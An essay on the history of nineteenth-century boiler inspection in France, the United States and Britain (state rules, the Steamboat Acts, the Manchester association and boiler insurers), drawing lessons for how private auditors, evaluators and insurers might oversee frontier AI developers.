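# What boiler inspection history teaches about private oversight of frontier AI

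## Why boilers burst, and what private oversight means for boilers and for AI

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which heat from a fire turns water into pressurized steam for an engine or heating system. In the nineteenth century, boilers powered mills, mines, ironworks, ships and railways, and their explosions killed thousands of people. In several industrial countries, private bodies did most of the regular inspection. Some were inspection associations, funded by boiler owners, that employed engineers to examine their members' boilers. Manchester, Mannheim and Mulhouse each had one. Others were insurance companies, in Manchester and in Hartford, Connecticut, that inspected the boilers they insured and paid if one exploded.

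A small number of developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Several current proposals would leave much of the checking of those developers to private evaluators, auditors and insurers. The long history of boiler inspection shows how such an arrangement works in practice, including what happens when it fails.

### How a boiler works and how it fails

A factory boiler of the 1860s was usually a cylinder about 20 to 35 feet long and five to seven feet across, made of riveted wrought-iron plates and set in brickwork. In a plain cylindrical boiler, the fire burned underneath. In a Cornish boiler, it burned inside a wide tube that ran through the water from end to end, and a Lancashire boiler had two such tubes. A feed pipe replaced the water that boiled away, and a float or glass gauge showed the water level. A weight or spring held the safety valve shut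 until the pressure passed a set limit and lifted it.

Steam pushes outward on the shell and stretches the plates. In a thin cylinder the stress around the circumference is pD/2t, where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. The stress along the length is half that. This is why boilers tended to rip along their lengthwise seams, and why a plate that has lost half its thickness bursts at half the pressure. Engineers express the margin as a factor of safety, which is the bursting pressure divided by the working pressure. A boiler that would burst at 300 pounds per square inch and works at 60 has a factor of five. If rust removes half the plate's thickness, the factor drops to two and a half, but the reading on the pressure gauge doesn't change.

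Water in a boiler at 60 pounds per square inch is far above its ordinary boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. Once a plate tears, the pressure falls and part of the water flashes into steam, which extends the tear and throws the pieces. The English engineer Edward Marten estimated in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that each cubic foot of water at that pressure had the explosive effect of one pound of gunpowder. A boiler that burst at Dudley in March 1866 worked at the same pressure and was 36 feet long and five and a half feet across. Two-thirds full, it would have held more than 500 cubic feet of water. One end of it landed about 200 yards away.

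The explosions were so violent that many people looked for a cause beyond steam pressure. One theory held that the steam broke down into its constituent gases, which then detonated. A Leicester jury accepted this explanation for an 1866 explosion, though Marten thought the manhole had weakened the boiler's shell. The question mattered for inspection because inspectors cannot check a boiler for an unknown cause. The engineering handbook *Steam* later credited boiler insurance associations in America and England with establishing that boilers burst because they are too weak for the pressure inside them, and that the weakness most often develops in use.

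Marten classified the causes of the 219 boiler explosions recorded in the United Kingdom between mid-1866 and mid-1870. He attributed 89 to worn, corroded or burnt plates, 69 to bad construction or want of repair, 28 to low water, scale or badly set flues, and 25 to excess pressure. The other eight had outside or uncertain causes.

Corrosion thins boiler plate from both sides. Bad feed water pits the inside, while leaking joints, damp masonry and wet ash corrode the outside, often where brickwork hides the damage. At Sheffield, a leaking seam reduced a plate to an eighth of an inch in about eighteen months, when new plates were commonly three-eighths of an inch thick. People also misjudged damage they could see. Two boilers at Aberaman in Wales exploded together in 1864 after those in charge had watched the pitting for years and thought it harmless.

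Bad construction mostly meant a shape that pressure could bend. Flat ends bulged, large manholes cut away too much of the shell, and long fire tubes caved in under the pressure around them unless the maker fitted strengthening rings. The tube of a new and otherwise well-made boiler at Burton-on-Trent collapsed in 1865 because it lacked rings. Marten knew of rows of boilers whose tubes had collapsed one after another while the people responsible still considered rings unnecessary. Cutting out old rivets and forcing old plates up to new ones during repairs also started cracks along the seams.

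Low water was the best-known cause of boiler explosions. Only a shallow layer of water covers the top of a fire tube, according to an account of William Fairbairn's boiler designs in Grace's Guide. A small drop in the water level therefore leaves iron with fire on one side and no water to cool it on the other. The iron softens, and the ordinary working pressure crushes it. Scale, the crust that impure water deposits, can cause the same failure in a full boiler by keeping water off the iron.

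Marten thought that investigators blamed low water far too often, and that boiler minders had taken the blame with almost no chance to defend themselves. At Abercarn in 1865, the stated cause was low water, although the tube had collapsed upwards from the bottom and its top showed no sign of overheating. He also doubted the popular belief that cold feed water entering a red-hot boiler causes an explosion. Experimenters had tried it without producing one, and feed water normally enters near the bottom and rises gradually up the sides.

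By contrast, *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016), a company history by TÜV NORD, a successor of the German inspection associations, gives lack of water as the most common cause in Germany, alongside poor maintenance and construction defects. Its example is the last recorded German explosion, at Bitterfeld in 1977, when a locomotive braked and its remaining water washed over overheated plates. This differs from the slow creep that Marten had in mind. Different boilers or different habits of investigation could explain the gap between the two countries. The stated cause also affected who was blamed, since low water is usually the stoker's fault and a rusted plate is the owner's.

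Finally, a safety valve can't protect a boiler if it is held down, stuck or cut off from the steam. In one of Marten's cases, someone fastened three bricks to the valve lever and lit the fires early, hoping to store up steam overnight for a good start in the morning. At Bilston, a valve that nobody ever used had stuck fast. Some valves sat on the steam pipe where closing the pipe cut them off from the boiler and left the steam no way out.

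### What an examination can find

Marten believed that periodic examination would have caught nearly all of these faults. He was chief engineer of the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, which sold examinations, so he had an interest in saying so. Whether he was right depends a good deal on the kind of examination.

An internal examination is the most complete examination that can reasonably be made of a boiler's inner and outer surfaces while it is shut down with its covers off. This definition comes from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *Recommended Administrative Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Rules and Regulations* (2005), a model text for American states. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Inspection of boilers and pressure vessels* requires the owner to first cool the boiler, drain and wash it, and remove the manhole plates. A person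 inside can then see pits, grooves, scale and bulging plates, and a person in the flues can see rust and the marks that leaks leave on the brickwork.

The owner cannot use the boiler during an inspection, and the inspector can examine only the parts a person can reach. Marten complained of flues so narrow that an inspector had to pull down the masonry. An inspection's findings can also go out of date quickly. On New Year's Day 1866, a locomotive boiler at Nottingham burst along a groove in the plate that a recent examination and test had not revealed.

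An external examination takes place while the boiler is running. The inspector can read the pressure and the water level, see how much weight the safety valve carries and whether it moves, look for leaks and watch the stoker, but cannot see the inside of the plates. The inspector might well notice bricks on the valve's lever, which would probably be gone by the time the boiler was cold and open for an internal inspection. For power boilers, the Alabama Administrative Code requires an internal inspection every year where the construction permits, and an external one under pressure if possible.

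In a hydrostatic test, the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above the working level to see whether it holds. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails the test generally leaks or splits without the violence of a steam explosion. The test suits new workmanship and boilers too cramped to enter. But the boiler is cold during the test, so the test can't show what happens when fire heats the plates unevenly or scale makes them overheat. Marten knew of dangerously corroded old boilers that had held double their working pressure. A boiler at Durham that worked at 30 pounds passed a test at 69, which showed a factor of safety of at least 2.3 on that day, with the boiler cold. Six months later it burst at a seam over the fire, where scale and mud had apparently let an ageing plate overheat.

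### Outside checks on frontier AI

In a third-party evaluation of frontier AI, an organisation other than the developer tests a model, for example to learn whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. An audit is a broader outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, and may include testing its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers should not be left to assess themselves, because the staff who judge whether a product is safe are under pressure to release it on time. They note that outside scrutiny is stricter for company accounts, cars, aircraft and food, and that in many such cases it began only after major disasters. Older industries also have decades of results, which AI lacks.

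Writers on AI oversight draw on different precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that borrow from nuclear regulation, some of which would let private auditors check governance and security while public bodies kept the safety-critical model tests. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, looks instead to insurers of buildings, electrical equipment, cars and reactors. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces insurers' role as safety regulators back to steam power. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would certify AI developers, though it admits some discomfort with leaving public safety standards to private actors whom voters cannot remove. Like Marten,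 some of these writers belong to the trade they recommend. Trout works for an AI insurer, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI.

### Five concepts

An inspector has a conflict of interest when they gain from a finding other than the accurate one. After a boiler explosion in St. Louis, the director of the National Board described the plainest case, an engineer on the owner's payroll whose boss wants today's production run finished before the repair (Claims Journal, *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast*, 2017). An outside inspector whom the owner pays and can replace has a milder form of the same conflict.

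Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. For example, an owner whose policy covers a new boiler has less reason to retire the old one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices add more care than the cover takes away. This is most likely when the insured had too little reason to take care in the first place. One such case is an owner who is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award and so not deterred by them. A small workshop owner whose boiler could wreck the street is in that position.

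Careful owners also tend to volunteer for inspection, and this self-selection makes inspection look more effective than it is. Marten observed in 1870 that a great many makers and users of boilers did not yet believe in periodic examination enough to adopt it. If the same people also neglected their boilers, an association's members would have had fewer explosions than non-members even if its inspectors had done nothing.

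Delegated authority is a public power that a private body exercises on the state's behalf, as when a German owners' association carried out legally required boiler inspections. According to TÜV NORD, the state later gave the associations the job of inspecting lifts, electrical installations and motor vehicles as well.

### Five features to follow

Inspection systems differ in who pays for the inspection, who must submit to it, who bears the loss when a machine fails, who can shut the machine down, and whether anyone can check the inspectors' results against actual failures.

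Owners may pay for inspection through a membership subscription, a fee or an insurance premium, or taxpayers may fund it. An inspector who depends on fees that one owner can withdraw has a reason to be lenient. Spreading subscriptions over hundreds of owners weakens that reason but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues see the same problem in AI and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

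According to the actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, the Manchester association of 1855 inspected boilers but did not cover losses, and the first company to offer both inspection and insurance followed in 1859. The founders of the Hartford company thought the combination was better than inspection alone. Munich Re, which now owns the company, says they expected insurance to guarantee the quality of inspections and give boiler owners an incentive to have them done.

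The effect of inspection can depend on who must submit to it. Missouri law required regular inspection of high-pressure boilers by a state inspector or an insurance company, but St. Louis was exempt, as Claims Journal reported in 2017 after a boiler the size of a van flew out of a box factory and landed in another firm's offices. The state was issuing more than 20,000 certificates a year for boilers and pressure vessels, and its inspections typically found about 2,000 in dangerous condition. Marten had opposed compulsory government inspection because he thought it would lift responsibility from the owners, whom he called the natural guardians of their boilers' safety. Brundage and colleagues have the opposite worry about AI, that only careful developers will bear the cost of audits and the public will stay exposed to the careless ones.

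An inspector's finding may be advice, a condition of insurance or an order. Under the National Board's model rules, an engineer employed by an insurer or another authorised agency may examine a boiler and declare it unsafe, but the state's chief inspector issues, withholds or revokes the certificate. Only the chief inspector or a deputy may stamp the boiler as condemned.

Checking the inspectors' results requires detailed records of explosions. Marten could not assign a cause to 397 of the 1,046 explosions in his first index, even though a burst boiler is loud and leaves fragments. Newspapers described the damage at length but left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and pressure. The private associations published more useful reports but omitted place names, so readers could not tell which explosion was which. Marten complained of this in 1866, but when he reprinted his own records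 six years later, he left out the names of all works and firms "as unnecessary".

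## Government inspection before the private associations, 1823–1852

Two governments tried to make boilers safe before owners' associations and insurers took up the work. France regulated boilers on land and water from 1823, and the United States regulated those on steamboats from 1838. France specified how thick a boiler had to be and inspected it only briefly afterwards. Congress at first required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors almost no rules about what to look for.

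### France: thick plates and a yearly visit

In 1823 the French interior minister banned high-pressure steam engines near homes after learning of explosions in England and the United States. The ban in effect kept the engines out of cities. Industrialists protested, partly because high-pressure engines burned less coal. The government then asked the Academy of Sciences for safety rules that both factory owners and their neighbours could accept. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz describes the rules as a compromise that reduced the danger and also made it legitimate to run these engines in towns.

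The Academy's commission, which included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère, proposed a safety valve that workers could not reach. It also proposed two alloy plates that would melt at the temperature steam reaches at the maximum pressure. In each département, a state mining engineer checked that boilers complied, stamped the valves and plates, and came back once a year.

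An official circular of 1828 added a formula for the thickness of the boiler:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness, d is the boiler's diameter and n is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The outside air presses on the boiler with one atmosphere, so the plates have to hold a pressure of n − 1. Fressoz gives no units for t and d, but millimetres for t and centimetres for d make sense. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, then needs 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres of iron. With both lengths in millimetres, the formula would require 75 millimetres, which is too thick for a boilermaker to have used.

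The French rules were meant to give a factor of safety of ten, twice what the Manchester association later recommended, and the formula gives roughly that. In the example, the first term is 7.2 millimetres. By the rule pD/2t, four atmospheres would stress plates of that thickness to about 28 megapascals. Wrought iron breaks at very roughly 300 megapascals, so the factor is a little over ten, ignoring the weakness of riveted seams. The remaining 3 millimetres seem to be a reserve for rust, which would fit the Mining Administration's stated aim that boilers should still withstand the test pressure after long use.

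The administration needed such a reserve because its engineers inspected only the outside of the boiler on their yearly visit and mostly checked that the required devices were present. An 1830 manual from the École centrale, an engineering school in Paris, said that the mining engineers knew little about boilers. It also said that owners who met the standard gained legal protection, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. The industrial society of Mulhouse refused to apply the 1828 rules strictly, because nobody could check whether a locked safety valve had stuck.

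State inspectors had a conflict of interest too, even though no owner paid them. An explosion suggested that the local mining engineer had failed to watch the boiler properly. Fressoz finds that the engineers' accident reports often blamed the workers instead of the condition of the machine.

French industrialists later complained that the thickness rule held back manufacturers, but boilermakers at an 1860 government inquiry gave other reasons why British rivals undercut them by 30 to 40 percent. They blamed more expensive coal and metal, and Britain's larger, better-equipped workshops. Fressoz thinks the rule even helped one invention, the engineer Julien Belleville's water-tube boiler, which heated water inside narrow tubes and sold well abroad. Under the rule's formula, a tube ten centimetres across needed less than four millimetres of iron at five atmospheres.

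France abolished the thickness rule in 1865 and came to rely largely on owners' associations for inspection. Its explosion rate in the 1860s was about six, close to the estimated rate in Britain, where the state had set no standard for factory boilers.

### Why Britain did not follow

France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, so it could set a standard before most of its boilers existed. Britain already had thousands. Applying a standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting existing ones would have given their owners an unfair advantage. The French Revolution had also abolished the trade associations that used to police workmanship, which left the state freer to regulate.

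*The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) reports that a House of Commons committee recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships in 1817. A bill to set a standard for steamboat boilers failed the same year. Opponents of regulation objected to inspectors entering private property and argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They also said that owners had every reason to prevent explosions, since an explosion would wreck their capital and reputation. But owners did not bear the losses of workers and neighbours unless a court made them pay.

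Rules for passenger steamers finally came in 1851, but they did not cover boilers on land. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry into a factory boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which took place only if someone had died. Recorded explosions rose from 12 in the 1810s to 104 in the 1840s and 248 in the 1850s. Bartrip accepts that more engines and better records explain part of the increase.

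### The Franklin Institute experiments

Most of the early disasters in the United States happened on rivers. Alabama passed a steamboat inspection law in 1826 and several states copied it, but these laws applied only to journeys within one state. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830, killing about sixty people, the House of Representatives asked the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate.

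Ingham's investigators made no progress with steamboat owners, who told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was studying the problem. He offered to pay for experiments, which the institute estimated would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first time the federal government had advanced money for private research.

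Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested the popular explanations one at a time. Its first boiler was a glass cylinder 14 inches long, fitted with thermometers and a gauge, so the team could compare the water level the gauge showed with the real one. A larger iron boiler stood in a brick furnace. To test the belief that feed water bursts an overheated boiler, the team injected water and found that the more they added, the further the pressure fell.

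In a quarry outside Philadelphia, the team gradually raised the pressure in a boiler until it exploded. This showed that a slow rise in pressure was just as dangerous as a sudden one, which Western steamboat men had thought was the only kind that could cause an explosion. The team also disproved the theory that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen.

One of their results counted against the French rules. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy in a fusible plate, and what remained no longer melted at the intended temperature. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that let heat reach it but shielded it from the pressure. Meanwhile a second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure how heat changed the strength of iron and copper.

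The institute recommended inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that few people on the rivers read its report. The report appeared in the institute's own journal, and only 500 other copies were printed. The commissioner of patents included long extracts in an 1849 report, of which 10,000 copies were printed. Even so, the Leicester jury that blamed exploding gases in 1866 was repeating a theory the institute had refuted thirty years earlier.

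### The Steamboat Act of 1838

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati that April and killed about 150 people. In July Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation. When a steamboat owner applied, the local federal judge appointed one or more inspectors, who could not have a stake in making engines or boilers. They had to examine the boilers every six months and the hull every year, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection.

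The Act required a "thorough examination" and a certificate stating whether, in the inspector's opinion, the boilers were sound and fit for use. It did not describe the examination, set a pressure or define "sound". Inspectors' only income from the work was five-dollar fees, and Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent. They consider even a careful visual inspection nearly useless without a hydrostatic test.

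Congress also tried to deter negligence through the courts. A crew member whose negligence killed someone could face up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had no assets that a court could seize.

### The Steamboat Act of 1852

In August 1852, 33 days after at least seventy people died in the loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson, Congress passed a second Steamboat Act. The act changed almost every part of the inspection system.

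| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspectors | Federal judge, when an owner applied | Customs collector, supervising inspector and judge, with Treasury approval |
| Inspectors' pay | $5 per inspection, from the owner | $200 to $2,000 a year, from the Treasury |
| Boiler examination | Every six months, with no criteria | Every year, with a hydrostatic test |
| Engineers | "Experienced and skilful", but no licence | One-year licence that inspectors could revoke |
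| After a refusal | No rule against trying another inspector | No new inspection until the owner fixed the defects |
| Supervision | None | Nine supervising inspectors |

Under the 1852 Act, owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspections, depending on the size of the boat, but the money went to the Treasury. Langlois and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the government now paid for inspections instead of the owners. An inspector no longer lost income by refusing a certificate, and one who took any payment beyond official pay lost the job and could go to prison.

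The inspector tested high-pressure boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure. The law also set a reference boiler, which was 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron and worked at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated all other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with this one. The reference boiler's factor of safety was a little under five, using the same rough figure for the strength of iron as before. The French formula would have required plates about 17 millimetres thick for the same boiler, nearly three times as thick. Congress accepted a much smaller safety margin than the French and relied on testing each boiler every year.

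The Act also required licensed engineers to report defects in their boats to inspectors, or lose their licences. Customs collectors passed one another the names of engineers who had lost a licence and of boats whose owners would not make repairs. Ferries, tugs and small canal boats were exempt, and boats without passengers stayed under the old system.

### What the explosion figures show

Langlois and colleagues tested the effect of both Acts on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries). They divided each year's explosions from 1825 to 1860 by the estimated miles that passengers and crew travelled. The rate fell from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.0056 in 1851, an average drop of about a tenth each year. Steamboats were getting much safer per mile well before Congress paid any inspector a salary.

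The three economists then fitted a regression to the logarithm of the explosion rate, controlling for the long-term trend, the average age of the fleet and the number of people the boats carried. They included a variable for the years from 1853 on. Its coefficient was −1.049, which implies about 65 percent fewer explosions than the model would otherwise predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). For deaths, the reduction was 83 percent. A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant, and they left it out of the published results.

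The number of explosions also fell, from 103 in the eight years up to 1852 to 47 in the eight years after, although travel grew by about 70 percent. These counts are calculated by multiplying the yearly rates by the traffic.

The timing also suggests that the Act helped. When the economists moved the break to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant drop, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, they found a smaller one. Something clearly changed around 1853, but the figures can't establish how much of the change was due to the Act, because boats were changing in other ways. Around 1850 owners widely adopted the "doctor", a separate pump that fed the boiler while the boat stood at a landing, where most explosions happened. Builders also replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and glass water gauges became practical. The Act required a water supply that worked when the boat was stopped,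 so it may have helped spread the pumps. The study has no comparison group of boats outside the Act to help separate these causes. Congress also acted in a bad year, with 16 explosions, so some improvement was likely anyway.

To see whether the trend had changed after the reform, the economists fitted separate equations to 1825–1851 and to the nine years 1852–1860, and a statistical test showed that the two periods differed. They made an arithmetic error, but the corrected figure, about 3.9, still passes the threshold of 2.71. However, nine data points are very few for an equation with four coefficients, and the estimated effect of crowding jumps from 0.4 in the earlier period to −15 in the later one. The data are enough to show that the level of explosions dropped, but they provide very little evidence about where the rate was heading afterwards.

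If the trend from before the Act had continued, the rate in 1853 would have been 0.0095. The actual rate was 77 percent lower. By 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42 percent, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stayed near 0.002. The series ends too early to show whether the Act lowered the rate for good or only brought forward, by ten years or so, an improvement that would have happened anyway.

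The figures also cannot show which part of the Act worked. Langlois and colleagues favour the hydrostatic test, and they suggest that government-funded research may have mattered more than either law, but their model does not measure the effect of the test or the research. The change from owners' fees to salaries may not explain why the second Act succeeded where the first failed, because the inspectors of 1838 also lacked a test, a standard and any supervision, and might have failed on a salary too. Only modern experiments have changed how inspectors are paid without changing the inspection itself.

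### Lessons for AI law

In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the law student Lindsey (2026) uses the steamboat Acts to criticise S.B. 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Lindsey argues that AI laws need precise rules and a central regulator, and that they should govern how people use a technology as well as how companies build it.

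The case for precise rules fits the contrast between 1838 and 1852, but other evidence in the same article weakens it. Lindsey also describes Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of four miles per hour. The rules were precise, but Parliament wrote them for heavy steam engines, and they still applied when light motor cars appeared. Lindsey's main complaint about S.B. 1047 is similarly that training costs were falling so fast that powerful models would soon cost less than its $100 million threshold. Congress could safely write a 110-pound limit into law because a boiler's strength follows from its dimensions and its iron, whereas training cost is a much poorer guide to what a model can do.

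The drop in explosions after 1852 came under a partly centralised system. The 1852 Act had the president appoint nine supervising inspectors, who met every year to set common rules for the local boards, heard appeals and could report negligent inspectors for dismissal. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, describes them as a quasi-independent board with broad powers to make rules, issue licences and decide cases. Lindsey says that the Act lacked a central body and that Congress supplied one only in 1871, but the text of the Act doesn't quite support this.

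Lindsey's best evidence that this was not enough is the *Sultana*, which exploded near Memphis in April 1865 with a badly patched boiler. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps, and an estimated 1,700 or more died. The disaster shows that local enforcement could fail, but it was a single case, at the end of a civil war and amid corruption in troop-transport contracts. Lindsey gives no explosion rates that would show whether the 1871 system did better.

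The argument for regulating use is stronger, and the 1852 Act supports it better than Lindsey acknowledges. The Act already licensed engineers, capped working pressure and fined captains who carried more passengers than their certificate allowed. It also punished anyone who weighted a safety valve, for example by putting bricks on its lever, which a law on boiler construction alone would not have covered.

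Lindsey does not discuss the inspectors' five-dollar fee, the part of the 1838 Act most relevant to the current dispute over who should pay AI auditors.

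## Britain, 1854–1901: from voluntary inspection to inspection by insurers

In the early 1850s no British official had the power to inspect a factory boiler. Government inspectors could make a textile mill guard its machinery, but Bartrip recounts that when a boiler killed people at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851, the local inspector could only report that the matter was outside his authority. Steam users in Manchester set up their own inspection service in 1855. Insurance companies overtook it within ten years, and for decades both kinds of organisation helped to keep the government out of boiler inspection. Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901.

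### Fairbairn's association

The engineer William Fairbairn had made boilers commercially since the 1830s and patented the Lancashire design in 1844. Coroners often asked him to explain explosions at inquests, and Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* traces the idea of an inspection association to the evidence he gave. At Stockport in 1851, Fairbairn proposed an association "either under the local authorities or under Government" that would keep registers of boilers. Two years later, after a boiler explosion killed seven people at Blackburn, he told the inquest that the owners should run the inspections themselves. He thought manufacturers would accept this more readily than government interference.

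In August 1854 Fairbairn and the cotton spinner Henry Houldsworth held a first meeting of interested manufacturers. The founders sent out 635 invitations, and 271 steam users had enrolled by 23 January 1855, when the Association for the Prevention of Steam Boiler Explosions formally began. It later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Fairbairn said its main purpose was the greatest practical safety in the use of steam, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

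Historians disagree about how close the government was to acting. Fressoz writes that the Home Office was threatening to set standards for factory boilers. Bartrip finds no clear sign of this, and suspects that Lancashire mill owners, already fighting the factory inspectors over machine guards, exaggerated the threat.

Any firm within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2, and then paid 30 shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector visited regularly, five times a year by Fressoz's account, and wrote a report, with one copy for the member and one for the association. The chief inspector would visit on request for an extra charge. Members also got advice on burning less coal, so the subscription benefited them even if their boilers would never have exploded.

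The association only advised its members. Under its rules, inspectors did not take over any responsibility from members or their employees. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could recommend a repair, but the owner could ignore the advice.

The association had no shareholders. Its members chose an unpaid executive committee of large steam users, so the people who supervised the inspectors also owned boilers that the inspectors examined. But the association depended little on any single subscription. According to Pole, it had 768 members in 1874, with 2,689 boilers and an annual income of £5,236. The average member contributed about £7, or little more than a thousandth of the total.

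Fairbairn had also wanted the association to investigate the theory of boilers, but his colleagues removed this from the programme. Pole attributes the refusal to their practical outlook. The colleagues may also have seen that any boiler owner could use the results without paying a subscription. Fairbairn went instead to the Royal Society and the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which paid for experiments on the strength of fire tubes, because engineers had no sound rule for designing them. His team put tubes of different sizes in a closed bath of water and raised the pressure around them until they collapsed.

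### The first boiler insurer

Some steam users refused to join the association because it lost no money when a boiler it had inspected burst. They wanted an inspector who would share the loss from a mistake, and several insurance companies formed to meet this demand. The association's committee thought insurance would cause more accidents, because it would "induce a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded".

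This is an early statement of the moral hazard argument. The committee and its critics could both have been right, because the committee was thinking about how careful the owner would be and the critics about how careful the inspector would be.

Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, left in 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. The next year he became chief engineer of the new Steam Boiler Assurance Company, also in Manchester. Fressoz says Longridge founded it with a London insurer. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association still had fewer than 2,000.

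The insurer was also cheaper. It charged 20 shillings a year for each boiler, against the association's original 30. Of the 20 shillings, 17 paid for inspection and three for insurance. On 10,000 boilers, the insurance portion came to £1,500 a year. Fressoz puts the explosion rate of insured boilers in the 1860s at about two per 10,000 a year, so this income could have covered £750 per explosion. At the national rate of about six, it could have covered only £250.

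Rivals soon appeared, with Marten's employer, the Midland company, starting in 1862 and the National Boiler Insurance Company in 1864. Three more followed between 1873 and 1882. Longridge resigned from the company he had started and set up one of these competitors, the Engine and Boiler Insurance Company, in 1878, as Science Museum Group's *British Engine Boiler & Electrical Insurance Co. Ltd* records. Insurers set premiums by the boiler's size and, above all, its age, so an owner who kept an old boiler paid more each year. This offset some of the moral hazard that worried the association.

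In 1865 Longridge's original company reorganised as the Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Company. It planned to contract with owners to keep their boilers in repair, according to Grace's Guide's *Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Co*. Such a contract could bias an inspector's judgement. He might report too many faults if the owner paid for each repair, because the company would earn more, or too few if the owner paid a fixed yearly sum, because the company would bear the cost of each repair.

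### Policies for £100

Combining inspection with insurance was supposed to make the inspector careful. But many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, as a cheap way to get them inspected. With so little money at stake, the insurer sometimes did not think the inspection worth the trouble.

Longridge's prices show how weak the incentive was. Suppose inspection alone explained why insured boilers had two explosions per 10,000 a year when the national average was six. Inspecting a boiler insured for £100 would then save the insurer £100 × 4/10,000 in claims, or about ten pence a year. The customer was paying 17 shillings, or 204 pence, for the inspection. If the visits cost the insurer anything like that much, it would save far more by skipping them. The avoided claims would be worth 17 shillings only if the policy were for more than £2,000.

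So even on much larger policies, the cost of claims alone probably did not persuade insurers to inspect. Customers wanted the inspections and had paid for them, and an insurer would have had trouble finding new customers if the boilers it insured kept exploding. But an inspection association had the same reasons to inspect.

The policies also did not cover the most serious losses. For much of the century, insurance against liability to the public was generally considered contrary to public policy. An explosion that killed twenty people in the street could therefore cost the insurer no more than one that wrecked an empty boiler house. In 1879 the *Bradford Observer* proposed that an insurer who had neglected to inspect should pay for "the real damage and compensation". Under such a rule, an insurer could have owed much more than the policy amount, but only if it was at fault.

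### The guarantee of 1864

Competition forced the association to drop its opposition to insurance, at least in practice. In 1864 it began to guarantee its inspections, promising to pay for damage to the boiler and surrounding property if a boiler exploded after its inspectors had approved it. By 1874 the limit was £300 per boiler. The guarantee excluded fire damage and did not settle who should compensate the injured or the families of the dead.

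Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name. The association said its main aim was to give a pledge of good faith in its inspections, and that protecting members from loss came second. The sums support the association's account. If its 2,689 boilers exploded as often as insured ones, it would have paid out about once every two years, at a yearly cost of roughly 3 percent of its income. It could easily cover these payments, but each one would have been a public admission that its inspectors had approved a boiler that exploded.

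Fairbairn still maintained before a parliamentary committee in 1870 that if an owner had submitted a boiler to inspection and the inspectors had done their work, neither could be blamed for an explosion.

The association survived until 1932, when it became part of the British Engine Boiler & Electrical Insurance Company, according to Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. Longridge had founded that company in 1878 under a different name.

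### What the inspectors could not do

Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated in 1870 that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers. Other witnesses put the national total at between 100,000 and 200,000, so at least four boilers in five had no outside inspection. Hiller's figure may be a little low, because *Steam Boiler Assurance Company*, a bookseller's description by Elton Engineering Books, gives nearly 20,000 for Longridge's company alone by the early 1870s. By the 1880s, insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers.

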